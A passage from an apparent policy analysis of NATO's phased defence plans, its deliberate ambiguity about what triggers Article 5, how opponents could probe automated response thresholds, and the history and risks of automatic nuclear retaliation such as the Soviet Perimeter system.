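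These are sensible measures, but they give Russia no indication of what will follow if the sabotage continues, so they are not phases. This criticism applies to NATO's policy on sabotage but only weakly to its plan for an invasion. The harder case lies between sabotage and invasion. A few hundred soldiers without insignia might seize a border town, and governments might then argue for a day about whether an armed attack had occurred. In 1967 NATO's chiefs thought a deliberate limited attack unlikely, but they warned that the Soviet Union and its allies might try one if NATO's defences stopped being credible. The attackers would seek a quick, limited success and then promptly call for negotiations. If enough local troops were nearby, they could begin to block such an attack under their own national authority while the allies argued, but the later phases would have to wait for an agreement.

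### Strikes on command and the nuclear risk

The most serious objection comes from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, whose *Победа в теории* (2026) argues that the last phase meets Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons. Those conditions include conventional aggression that threatens the state's existence or sovereignty.

The doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 gives this argument some support. It refers to conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity. Missile strikes on the headquarters directing an invasion would not obviously pose such a threat. But the doctrine also lists attacks on facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border. NATO's last phase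 could easily involve such a launch, since Grynkewich wants an "overwhelming mass" of cheap weapons. A command post may also control both conventional and nuclear forces, and NATO might not know which posts do.

In late September, shortly before the speech, Russia wrote to NATO's leaders that it was ready to use its whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons, if they tried to blockade Kaliningrad by air or sea. Strikes on Kaliningrad's air defences in the first hours of a war could look like the start of a blockade. Three days after the speech, Москва 24's *Полянский заявил, что РФ вынуждена готовить военный ответ на план "теории победы"* (2026) reported that the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky had said the plan forced Russia to prepare a military response. Russian officials have an interest in sounding alarmed, but a commentary in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên, *Luận thuyết ứng phó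 giả định của NATO*, also warns that Moscow could see strikes on its command systems as a strategic threat.

Besides citing the limited aim, Grynkewich replies that nuclear threats would bring the allies closer together and that NATO could respond to any escalation by an adversary. The prospect of a NATO response may deter a Russian leader who is considering nuclear use as a way to win. It does less to deter one who wrongly believes that NATO is about to destroy his ability to retaliate, because he thinks he is running out of time.

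A better reply is that Ukraine has struck refineries, factories and fuel depots inside Russia with long-range weapons, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows its leaders to use them in certain conditions but does not require them to. But Ukraine has far fewer missiles than NATO and no nuclear weapons, so a similar strike by NATO could frighten Moscow more.

Gordon, Gramer and Michaels, in *Der neue Nato-Plan zu Vereitelung eines russischen Angriffs*, quote Grynkewich as saying that in the last phase enemy commanders would be unable to control their troops. They would then also be unable to order them to stop. NATO might accept that, because by then it would be relying on force rather than persuasion. If it also wants Moscow to be able to end the war, it would have to leave some links between the Russian leadership and the front intact, although those links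 could carry orders to keep attacking.

### Where machine speed breaks the phases

Phasing fails if the first strike destroys the means of reply. Suppose an alliance keeps 30 missile launchers for its next phase and needs at least 12 of them. A salvo arrives within ten minutes and destroys four fifths of the launchers it can reach. If it can reach all 30, only 6 survive, too few for the next phase. If half are out of range, 18 survive and governments can take a day to decide. A machine could launch the missiles before the salvo arrived, but the alliance would then have jumped to a later phase because of a warning that might be false. Moving the launchers out of range is safer where there is room. South Korea has less room than NATO because North Korean missiles can reach all of its territory.

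A cyber attack could have the same effect without damaging a launcher. NATO's plan depends on what Mint calls a "data backbone", a network that shares targets among allied forces instantly. If an intruder shut it down at the start, the allies might be unable to coordinate the later phases. They would need another, slower way to pass orders, and practice in using it.

Phasing also fails when the steps follow one another faster than governments can respond to them. Suppose Russia's leaders need an hour to learn what NATO has done, two to decide to stop and one to get the order to the front. A halt then takes four hours. If NATO takes a new step every 45 minutes, it will have taken five more before the first can have any effect. Worse, NATO officers will see the enemy still advancing and conclude that each step has failed. Faster NATO software would not help, since the delay is on Russia's side.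 NATO would have to wait, but Russian forces might use those four hours to dig in. When both sides respond automatically, neither may leave the other time to stop.

Many fast attacks do not raise this problem. During the blocking phase, machines might shoot down hundreds of drones in an hour, each in seconds, while the political situation stayed the same all day, with Russia attacking and the allies holding. The event that would start the last phase is much slower. A brigade in reserve 300 km behind the front, moving by road at 25 km/h, would take 12 hours to arrive, and allied sensors would probably detect it leaving. Ministers could meet in that time. Automating the defence could even give them longer to think, because troops could hold the line without a minister's approval for every shot.

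Grynkewich also expects NATO to see an attack coming in time to deploy its forces, which would give governments days or weeks before the first shot. In 1967 NATO's chiefs likewise thought there would probably be a period of rising tension, perhaps lasting weeks or months, but they told planners to prepare for an attack with little or no warning. That is still good advice, because even if warning comes in time, governments may disagree about what it means.

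The early missile strikes on Russian command posts are the part of the plan where acting quickly conflicts with getting political approval. They would take minutes to carry out but could change the whole war, and public accounts differ on whether they would wait for a separate phase. Новини.LIVE reports that it is still unclear whether European politicians would approve strikes on Russian territory at all. Governments could insist on making that decision themselves at the time, even if machines did most of the blocking. The air defences in Kaliningrad would go on firing at allied troops and pilots while ministers deliberated.

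## Leaving the threshold for a response unclear

NATO's sequence for defeating an invasion starts with an armed attack, and the allies deliberately leave open what would count as one. General Grynkewich confirmed this in October 2026 in an interview with the broadcaster TVP World, according to Zerkalo.az's *НАТО намеренно сохраняет неопределенность вокруг применения 5-й статьи*. In September, Secretary General Mark Rutte said that NATO would "never exactly tell anyone when Article 5 is exactly triggered". His reason, according to London Business News' *NATO chief refuses to reveal what would trigger Article 5*, was that an adversary who knew the threshold could work out how far it was safe to go.

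### Why allies prefer a vague threshold

Suppose NATO announced that it would treat sabotage as an armed attack once the sabotage had killed ten people. An adversary could then burn down an empty warehouse every week and expect no military reply. In theory, an adversary who does not know the threshold has to stay further below it.

Publishing a line also shows an adversary what lies outside it. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that did not include South Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June. Historians still disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin, who approved the invasion.

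Leaving the threshold unclear also lets the allies avoid arguing over where to set it. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, has said he does not want "some Article 5" to drag his country into a war, according to the Ukrainian outlet Fakty. Estonia would presumably want a much lower threshold than Slovakia. Because the Council decides by consensus, a published threshold would probably be set where the most reluctant member wanted it, and the countries nearest Russia might end up with a worse promise than the vague one they have now.

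An unclear threshold also gives governments time to find out who was responsible for an attack. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day Poland and NATO thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. If the allies had publicly promised to retaliate for any deadly missile on their territory, they would have been under pressure to retaliate against Russia before learning that the missile was probably Ukrainian.

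### How vagueness can fail

An opponent who does not know the threshold can try to find it with smaller attacks. Suppose Russian planners rate attacks from 0 to 100 by severity and think NATO's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. They would then give an attack at 50 an even chance of crossing it. If they carry out an attack at 40 and NATO does not respond, they can conclude that the threshold is above 40, and the chance that an attack at 50 crosses it falls to one in six. An unclear threshold deters only while the opponent thinks it may be low, and each unanswered attack is evidence that the threshold is higher than the opponent feared.

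In the summer of 2026 a Russian cruise missile fell in Poland and drones loaded with explosives turned up at and near Leipzig's airport. Julianne Smith, the US ambassador to NATO from 2021 to 2024, argues in *Russia’s Hybrid Warfare Is Becoming More Brazen* that Vladimir Putin has every reason to continue as long as he loses no more than a drone with each provocation. She does not think that responding case by case amounts to deterrence. Rutte says the allies impose considerable consequences on Russia, not all of them visible, according to Digi24's *NATO, divizată în privința unui răspuns mai ferm la provocările Rusiei*. Outsiders cannot check this, or tell whether Russia has avoided larger attacks because the threshold is unclear or because its army is busy in Ukraine.

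Allies that are vague with Russia about their threshold for a response can also become unclear about it among themselves. In December 2024 NATO official James Appathurai said that allies had to be clearer with Russia and each other about what would trigger a response, according to natoaktual.cz. Clarity among allies matters more to the forces on the spot, and pilots' rules can be clear to them while remaining secret. But in October 2025 some allies required their pilots to confirm a threat by eye, while others let them fire on radar data or on an object's course and speed, the Bulgarian newspaper Trud reported, citing the Financial Times. Estonia said at the time that it would shoot down Russian aircraft "if there is a need", according to Fox News' *NATO allies clash after Russian jets breach airspace, testing alliance resolve*. That may be useful to tell Moscow, but pilots need to know when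 a shootdown would be needed.

### Adding up small attacks

The Council also judges cyber attacks case by case. In 2021 the allies added that significant cumulative cyber activities "might, in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack (SecureWorld, 2021). Estonia's defence ministry told Defense One (2021) that a long series of operations could do as much damage as a single large attack. At a briefing around 1 December 2026, a senior NATO official named sanctions, expelling diplomats and changing military deployments as possible responses to a large cyber attack, according to OBOZ.UA's *Гибридные атаки России могут привести к применению Статьи 5 НАТО*.

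Some allies want to define a cumulative threshold for sabotage and other hybrid attacks, meaning hostile acts short of open war. Adevărul's *Europa ezită, în timp ce atacurile rusești se intensifică* reports that two NATO diplomats told Politico this would send Russia a clear signal. The discussion was still informal in September, and UNN's *NATO has begun discussing Article 5 because of Russian hybrid attacks* reports that there was no consensus.

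A definite rule would be awkward to apply. Suppose each act of sabotage scores 12 points and 100 points within a year amount to an armed attack. Russia could carry out eight acts every year without reaching the threshold, because they total only 96 points. Suppose instead that ten acts occur and investigators are 80 percent sure, separately for each, that Russia was behind it. At least nine must be Russia's to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is only 38 percent. Evidence of a common organiser would help far more than slightly better evidence about each act, because it would link many of them at once.

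International lawyers already accept that a series of small armed incidents with a common purpose can amount to an armed attack. Paul Ducheine, a brigadier-general at the NATO Defense College, takes the idea further in Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026). He imagines a day in 2031 when a corrupted phone update disables payments, ransomware stops trains across Europe and sabotage cuts off Stockholm's power. Probably none of these would be an armed attack alone, and they have different victims and perpetrators. Ducheine argues that the Council could add up the victims and perpetrators as well as the damage, if the perpetrators were sufficiently connected. In his scenario, it does so two days after the attacks. He concedes that gathering reliable evidence often takes much longer and that the connections may be hard to prove.

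### Taiwan and the evidence on clear commitments

For decades, the United States has used strategic ambiguity over Taiwan, committing neither to respond to a Chinese attack nor to stay out. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* explains that this aims to deter China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence. NATO's ambiguity is not meant to restrain its own allies, because none is tempted to provoke Russia in the way Taiwan might be tempted to declare independence. The Taiwan case therefore only partly supports ambiguity in Europe.

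Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that ambiguity suited a time when China was weak and aligned with the United States, but that it now risks hiding American resolve from a China able to use force. But IAI's *US clarity with China is a dangerous mistake* argues that China would have good reason to doubt a formal promise. It also points out that few people concluded that the policy had become clear after President Joe Biden said in October 2021, and later repeated, that the United States had a commitment to defend Taiwan.

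Direct evidence is thin. In a November 2019 survey experiment, described in War on the Rocks, Alastair Iain Johnston and three colleagues tested how the terms of American support affected opinion in Taiwan. Each respondent considered a Chinese attack under one of six randomly assigned conditions. The researchers broadly endorsed ambiguity, but a reply in the same publication argued that their results supported clarity instead. A survey in Taiwan also cannot show what would deter Beijing.

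Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, tested another worry, that a president who makes a vague nuclear threat may feel forced to carry it out. They gave 1,000 Americans a story in which North Korea launches a chemical attack despite a US threat, and varied the wording of the threat and what the president did next. They found no evidence that vague threats created this pressure. That eases the worry about accidental commitment, but an opponent may also take a threat less seriously if the leader can drop it without political backlash at home.

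This is close to a result in game theory. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky et al., 2026) models a challenger who does not know whether a defender is willing to fight. If backing down does the defender little harm, an unwilling defender has reason to bluff. The challenger knows this and sometimes tests the threat, and war follows when the defender turns out to be willing. But threats that are very damaging to abandon can also cause more wars, by forcing unwilling defenders to fight. The model does not compare vague wording with clear wording, though a vague threat is presumably less damaging to abandon because nobody can prove that the defender broke its word.

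There is more historical support for precision. South Asian Voices' *Advancing Without Attacking in India Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* explains the political scientist Dan Altman's argument that states often gain ground by getting around an opponent's red line without crossing it. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, for example, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers then flew supplies over the blockade, which left the Soviets to decide whether to shoot. In Altman's account, red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable. Deliberately vague lines are mostly grey area, though precise lines with gaps have the same problem.

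### How an opponent can find a machine's threshold

Lord Robertson, NATO's secretary general in 2001, expects the allies to recognise an attack that justifies Article 5 when they see it, as they did then, according to Dnes.bg's *Руски хакерски атаки може да задействат Член 5 в бъдеще*. A fixed rule cannot capture that judgement because it needs a definite condition, such as a speed, a distance or a score. Governments can keep the condition secret, but if a machine that applies the rule always responds in the same way, an opponent can discover the condition by testing.

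Suppose a system scores intrusions from 0 to 100 and responds to any that score 62 or more. The opponent does not know this number, so it starts in the middle of the range and halves the remaining range with each probe.

| Probe | Score | Response | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 50 and 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Yes | 50 and 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | Yes | 50 and 62.5 |
| 4 | 56.3 | No | 56.3 and 62.5 |
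| 5 | 59.4 | No | 59.4 and 62.5 |
| 6 | 60.9 | No | 60.9 and 62.5 |
| 7 | 61.7 | No | 61.7 and 62.5 |

Seven probes shrink the range to 100 ÷ 2⁷, which is about 0.8, so the opponent knows the threshold to within one unit.

In this case only two probes set off a response, but with a lower threshold all seven could. An opponent who will accept no more than two responses can still find the threshold to the nearest whole number in at most 14 probes. It tries 14, 27, 39, 50 and so on, making each step one unit shorter than the last. After the first response, it returns to the last safe level and climbs one unit at a time. If the threshold is 62, the first response comes at 69 and the second at 62, on the eighth probe. But the opponent may not need to find the exact threshold. After five probes it already knew that 60 was safe, without having set off a response.

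Testing is harder in practice because the opponent has to guess how the system will score each intrusion, and because bad weather or a broken radar can prevent a response that the rule required. A rule with several conditions doesn't take much longer to map. Four separate limits would take 28 probes if the opponent could test them one at a time. A learned model would also have a boundary that the opponent could find, as long as it treated identical cases the same way.

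A common rule for the whole alliance would make it easier for an opponent to test the threshold, because a probe over Romania would also reveal how the alliance would respond over Estonia. At present the opponent has to learn several countries' rules, so national caveats give the alliance some accidental protection.

Attackers risk the least when they probe in cyberspace, where a failed attempt may set them back very little. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) models an attacker who does not know how much suspicion triggers an automated defender to act. The attacker starts with a guess and revises it whenever the defender acts on a computer that the attacker controls.

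### What it costs to hide the threshold

Governments could approve a range, say 50 to 70, and let SACEUR move the threshold within it. An opponent who had discovered that the threshold was 62 could not rely on that a month later, but could still rely on there being no response at 49. A wider range would make the threshold harder to guess, but the machine would sometimes use force over minor incidents and sometimes tolerate serious harm. The allies' lawyers would have to show that force was necessary even at the lowest setting. They would also have to explain why the commander had let a worse intrusion pass the week before, and the country that suffered that intrusion would want the same explanation.

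The changes should also come at irregular times. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) uses game theory to model defenders who periodically retake compromised computers. If the defence is predictable, the attacker does best either to strike as soon as it sees that a computer has recovered or to wait for the defender's next move. An opponent that knew when NATO changed its thresholds could similarly test them just after each change and have the most time to use what it learned.

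A second remedy is to respond at random. Suppose the chance of a response rises steadily from zero at a score of 40 to certainty at 80. An intrusion scoring 60 then draws a response half the time, and an opponent would need almost a hundred probes at that level to measure the chance to within ten percentage points. But a rough estimate may be enough. If the opponent gains 10 from every attack and loses 30 from every response, it gains on average by attacking whenever the chance of a response is below one third, which here means any attack scoring below about 53.

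Randomness is also hard to reconcile with the law of self-defence, because a random draw cannot make a shot necessary. At most it could decide when to withhold a lawful shot, and a minister might then have to tell a bombed town that the software had withheld fire at random. Randomising patrol routes and radar positions avoids these problems and still makes the defence harder to map.

Leaving decisions above a set level to human discretion is more promising. A machine could shoot down uncrewed drones under a fixed rule and refer everything else to a person. An opponent could find the point at which the machine hands over, but that would not reveal what the person would decide. A named official would also remain responsible for the larger decision, which makes the arrangement easier to defend in court and in parliament. The drawback is a delay that an opponent can exploit. If decisions about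 crewed aircraft always go to a higher authority, the opponent can send a crewed helicopter to gain a few minutes.

Sawada and colleagues suggest automating the signals instead and leaving the decision to fight open. Before a crisis, a state would commit itself, by law or through software, to take visible steps, such as changing its alert level, according to how willing it later is to fight. In their model, this reduces the risk of war when the state cannot make its threats hard enough to abandon. But the rule has to reveal weakness as well as strength, so a NATO version would have to show Moscow when the allies were unwilling to fight. It is hard to imagine 32 governments agreeing to that.

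### Clear rules at the border

The best compromise is probably to have clear rules for local defence and to stay vague about larger retaliation. Poland's planned no-fly zone is an example of a clear local rule. If an opponent learns the exact threshold for shooting down drones, little harm follows as long as anything it can do just below that threshold is tolerable. Governments should choose the threshold on that basis and assume that opponents will eventually learn it. Retaliation against Russian territory would have no automatic threshold, so Russia could not discover one by probing. The allies would still need to discuss, in exercises and in private, which attacks might justify it.

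If drones that fly too low or too slowly to trigger the local rule begin to hit power lines, the rule's threshold is in the wrong place. If crews repeatedly disagree about similar intrusions, the rule is not as clear as the people who wrote it think. The part left vague would be failing if arson and cyber attacks, which no air defence rule can stop, grew more destructive while the allies went on consulting.

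An attack that killed people would be the hardest test of an unclear threshold. UNN's *NATO has no clear "red line" for invoking Article 5* reports that Deividas Matulionis, an adviser to Lithuania's president, thinks the affected countries would then ask to invoke Article 5. Deschide.md's *NATO trebuie să pregătească un răspuns ferm* reports that Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, expects only "a very serious discussion" and says the allies have not agreed on a definition in advance. If that discussion ended without a decision, Russia would learn that the vagueness had hidden disagreement among the allies.

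NATO governments already show some signs of disagreement. On 2 December 2026 their foreign ministers dropped the idea of a joint statement on Russia's hybrid attacks before anyone had drafted it, according to BolNews' *NATO Divided Over Russia Threats Amid Brussels Talks*. Some governments feared that a public accusation would raise tensions, and Washington was reluctant to complicate its peace talks over Ukraine. At the meeting, Estonia's foreign minister, Tsahkna, asked for clear red lines. The governments might still unite after a deadly attack, as they did in 2001, but Moscow now has some reason to doubt that they would.

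## The argument for automatic response

If Moscow doubts that 32 governments would agree to respond to an attack, NATO could try to remove the doubt by choosing the response in advance and letting machines carry it out. The strongest case for this combines arguments from several writers, most of whom want something narrower. Much of it comes from nuclear strategy, where people have argued about automatic retaliation since around 1960.

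### Speed, survival, consent and consistency

The most common claim is that only a machine can act in time. The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) point out in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. They cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes.

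Tadross and Long (2026), in *AI Decision Advantage in NATO*, apply the argument to the alliance. Like the NATO planner who expects a quick Russian land grab, they fear that the allies would decide too late, and they put the critical period at 72 hours. They write for Scale AI, which sells the AI agents they recommend for sorting sensor data and testing plans. These agents would work "under human authority", and the Council could meet several times in 72 hours, so the argument is a better case for faster staff work than for automatic response.

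Automatic systems can also respond when leaders cannot give orders. If a strike kills a president before she orders a response, a machine that already has its instructions can still carry them out. On a smaller scale, an air defence battery with instructions set in advance can still act after jamming cuts it off from its headquarters.

Lowther and McGiffin also offer a way to settle consent beforehand. In their follow-up five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, a newly elected president goes through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and chooses a response to each. In a crisis, the system matches the real attack to the closest scenario. In manual mode it shows the president the earlier choice, and in automatic mode it carries that choice out. Allied governments could do the same and have their arguments before a crisis. But even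 the closest scenario may differ greatly from the real attack. A president might have chosen one response to 200 Russian missiles and another to a single North Korean one, and then face five missiles from a Russian submarine whose crew has mutinied.

Proponents argue that a rule is consistent because it treats similar cases alike, whoever is on duty. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the designers of the Soviet missile warning system made this argument. They said that experts write, test and keep improving the algorithm, while an operator has less training and may be in a bad emotional state. They eventually removed a visual channel that let operators assess the missile situation for themselves. Yet Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that when the system indicated American launches in September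 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation and rightly judged the alarm false.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) fairly describes when the designers' argument holds. Systems that follow written rules, such as an airliner's autopilot, are often more reliable than people in predictable settings but often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. Ten officers who face an unforeseen case may make different mistakes, and one of them may get it right, but if all ten follow the same rule, they will all make the same mistake.

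### A threat nobody can take back

Automation might also prevent an attack. Retaliation can be so dangerous that a government would rather not carry it out even after being attacked. If Russia seized an Estonian town, for example, strikes on bases in Russia might bring a wider war without freeing the town. An attacker who foresees this reluctance will not believe the threat to retaliate. If a machine will retaliate regardless of the consequences, and nobody can switch it off, the attacker has more reason to believe the threat.

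Thomas Schelling, who later helped to run the Proud Prophet war game, imagined a "little black box" that would start a war between two countries if a certain combination came up on any day before the opponent complied. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) quotes his argument that the more automatic the device, the less an opponent gains by prolonging the crisis to test its owner's nerve. If the chance of war were 1 percent a day, it would reach 26 percent after 30 days and 63 percent after 100. But the owner runs the same risk. If the opponent agreed to comply at once but needed a week to withdraw its troops, both countries would face a 7 percent chance of war.

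In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, RAND strategist Herman Kahn took the logic of automatic response to its extreme. He imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to a device that could destroy all human life. The computer would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the machine did well on most of these counts but rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

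Kahn's objection also applies to much smaller machines. The threat is believable because nobody can stop the machine, which also means nobody can correct its mistakes. A machine with an off switch is safer, but an attacker may expect its owner to use the switch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists bypassing "human firebreaks to escalation" among the risks AI could pose to nuclear stability. The commitment argument depends on removing one of those firebreaks, the ability of a person to stop the response.

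### How likely a response has to seem

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody responds and loses 40 if somebody does. If the chance of a response is p, the attacker's expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p. This is zero when p is 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent, so the attacker should expect a loss if the chance of a response is any higher.

Automation therefore changes the decision only if the attacker thinks people would respond less than 20 percent of the time. If Russia put the chance that NATO would respond at 30 percent, it would already be better off not attacking. If it put the chance at 10 percent, a machine could deter it, even if Russia doubted that NATO had switched it on. If q is the chance that the machine is on, the chance of a response is q + 0.1(1 − q), which reaches 20 percent when q is only one in nine.

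The 20 percent threshold assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting. If its leaders expect to lose 10 even if they wait, perhaps because they fear a coup, they will attack unless the chance of a response is above 40 percent. An attacker may also believe that the machine will eventually fire by mistake. Holding back then protects it less, and it has a reason to try to destroy the machine first.

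### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union considered building an automatic retaliation system, and accounts disagree about how far it got. The best-documented part is Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Podvig explains that it used missiles carrying radio transmitters to send the launch order to the silos, bypassing the command posts in between. *The Dead Hand* (Smith 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a missile took off from Kapustin Yar and, about forty minutes later, an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. According to Ryabikhin, the Russian defence ministry states on its website that Perimeter entered service in 1986. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty.

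Perimeter could not start a war without prior action by Soviet leaders. If they suspected an attack, they would first have sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The command also authorised a reserve command post to give that order, but only after the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

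Nobody outside Russia knows how much choice the officers at the reserve post had. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains contradictory testimony. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had explored a trigger that would react to light, seismic shock, radiation or air density, but had stopped work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other former officials said that the military had deployed the trigger, for use only in crises.

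A Soviet document from 1985 supports Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that too little attention had gone to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary", according to the translation in Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). His complaint suggests that the system did not exist. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among Soviet leaders and that Soviet forces never operated in a fully automated mode. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, has said Russia has modernised Perimeter. Rumours that it now runs on artificial intelligence are unconfirmed.

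Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary because a secret machine deters nobody, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two Soviet insiders who explained to the magazine Wired that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who sees an alarm and fears he will be dead in ten minutes has a reason to launch at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to find out whether the alarm is false.

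The best argument in the nuclear debate for a system like Perimeter is that it gives people more time to decide. But gaining that time requires only that the authority to retaliate survives, and officers in a deep bunker can hold that authority without an automatic trigger.

### The American proposal and its critics

The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 would go further than Perimeter because it would not need to wait for a nuclear explosion. It would detect incoming weapons, select one of the president's approved responses and order forces to carry it out. They presented it as one of four ways to cope with shorter warning times. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, and American weapons placed close enough to adversaries to push them into arms control. They said choosing among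 these was not their main concern.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that warning time has shrunk much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic weapon that glides through the atmosphere, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast seriously threaten Washington, but they already did during the Cold War. O'Brien would rather spend money on mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

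He also argues that an automated system would struggle with the false and missing data of a real crisis. AI has improved so much since 2019 that this objection is weaker now for ambiguous data. It still holds for missing data, because an enemy that destroys satellites and cuts communications leaves both people and machines with little information.

Michael Horowitz, quoted in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), adds that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train the warning software entirely on simulated attacks. He also thinks that a country whose submarines can always retaliate can tolerate shorter warning. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on such a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the first. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either. It can launch American missiles before they are destroyed in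 their silos, but it cannot stop the missiles already on their way to American cities.

To prevent false alarms, the follow-up article proposes that a warning go forward only if several algorithms of different design agree. If they disagree, a person steps in. How much this helps depends on whether the algorithms fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three algorithms gives a false alarm in 1 test out of 100. If their errors are independent, all three will give a false alarm together once in a million tests. If a tenth of each one's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a faulty satellite that feeds all three, this will happen about once in a thousand tests.

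An article in War on the Rocks raises the possibility of a middle course, in which the president gives a delayed order to retaliate. Presumably, the order would still stand if the president died, and there would be time to cancel it if no warheads arrived. This would keep much of the advantage of automation, provided that somebody with the power to cancel it survived.

### Testing automated threats on British politicians

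The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and Russia has not. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), first circulated as *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation would make a Russian nuclear threat more effective. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other a computer launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

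| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
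| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

Members of the public each read one randomly chosen version, while the MPs read both in random order. The second and third studies left out the first study's statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two versions more alike and the test harder.

The effects were modest. In the first study, of 117 MPs, automation raised the share strongly opposed to using force from 10.9 to 20 percent, a difference of about ten people. In both versions, between 42 and 47 percent still supported force. The researchers also expected an automated threat to increase support for military spending, which would disadvantage Russia, but the first study found no significant effect. Support may already have been too high to rise much.

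The MPs were more willing to back down even though they found the automated threat no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving way to a machine. Johnson similarly argues that stepping back damages reputation less when the danger comes from something outside either side's control.

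The experiments also skipped the hardest step for a real government, which is proving that the machine is on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would be unlikely to show an enemy its source code and would have a reason to bluff. They think a reasonable chance that the machine is on might still be enough, which fits the one-in-nine calculation above.

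For NATO, the results are more of a warning than a recommendation. They concern an invader who uses automation to keep the allies from rescuing Estonia, and no similar experiment has tested an automated NATO threat on Russian officials. If automation does make threats more believable, it will strengthen aggressors' threats as well as defenders'.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose an alliance faces a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that would do 100 units of damage, and automation cuts the chance to 1 percent. That prevents an average of 4 units of damage a year. Suppose automation also creates a 0.5 percent chance each year of a mistaken response that would do 1,000 units of damage. That adds an average of 5 units a year, so automation leaves the alliance slightly worse off.

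| Change to the example | Saved per year | Lost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| People would make the same mistake in 0.2% of years anyway | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Automation cuts the risk of attack only to 3% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Any attack that still comes grows into a war costing 300, because the machine responds | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| A mistaken response costs only 20 but happens in 10% of years | 4 | 2 | +2 |

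Supporters of automation can reasonably insist on the second row, because people make mistakes too and only the additional mistakes count against automation. The fourth row, which is easy to forget, covers the case where an automatic threat fails to deter. The threat then has to be carried out, and the alliance suffers the losses of a war that a hesitant government might have avoided.

In the original example, the break-even chance of a mistaken response under automation is 0.4 percent a year. The alliance would need about 750 years of operation without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower. Simulations can supply many more years, but they cover only the situations that their designers thought to include.

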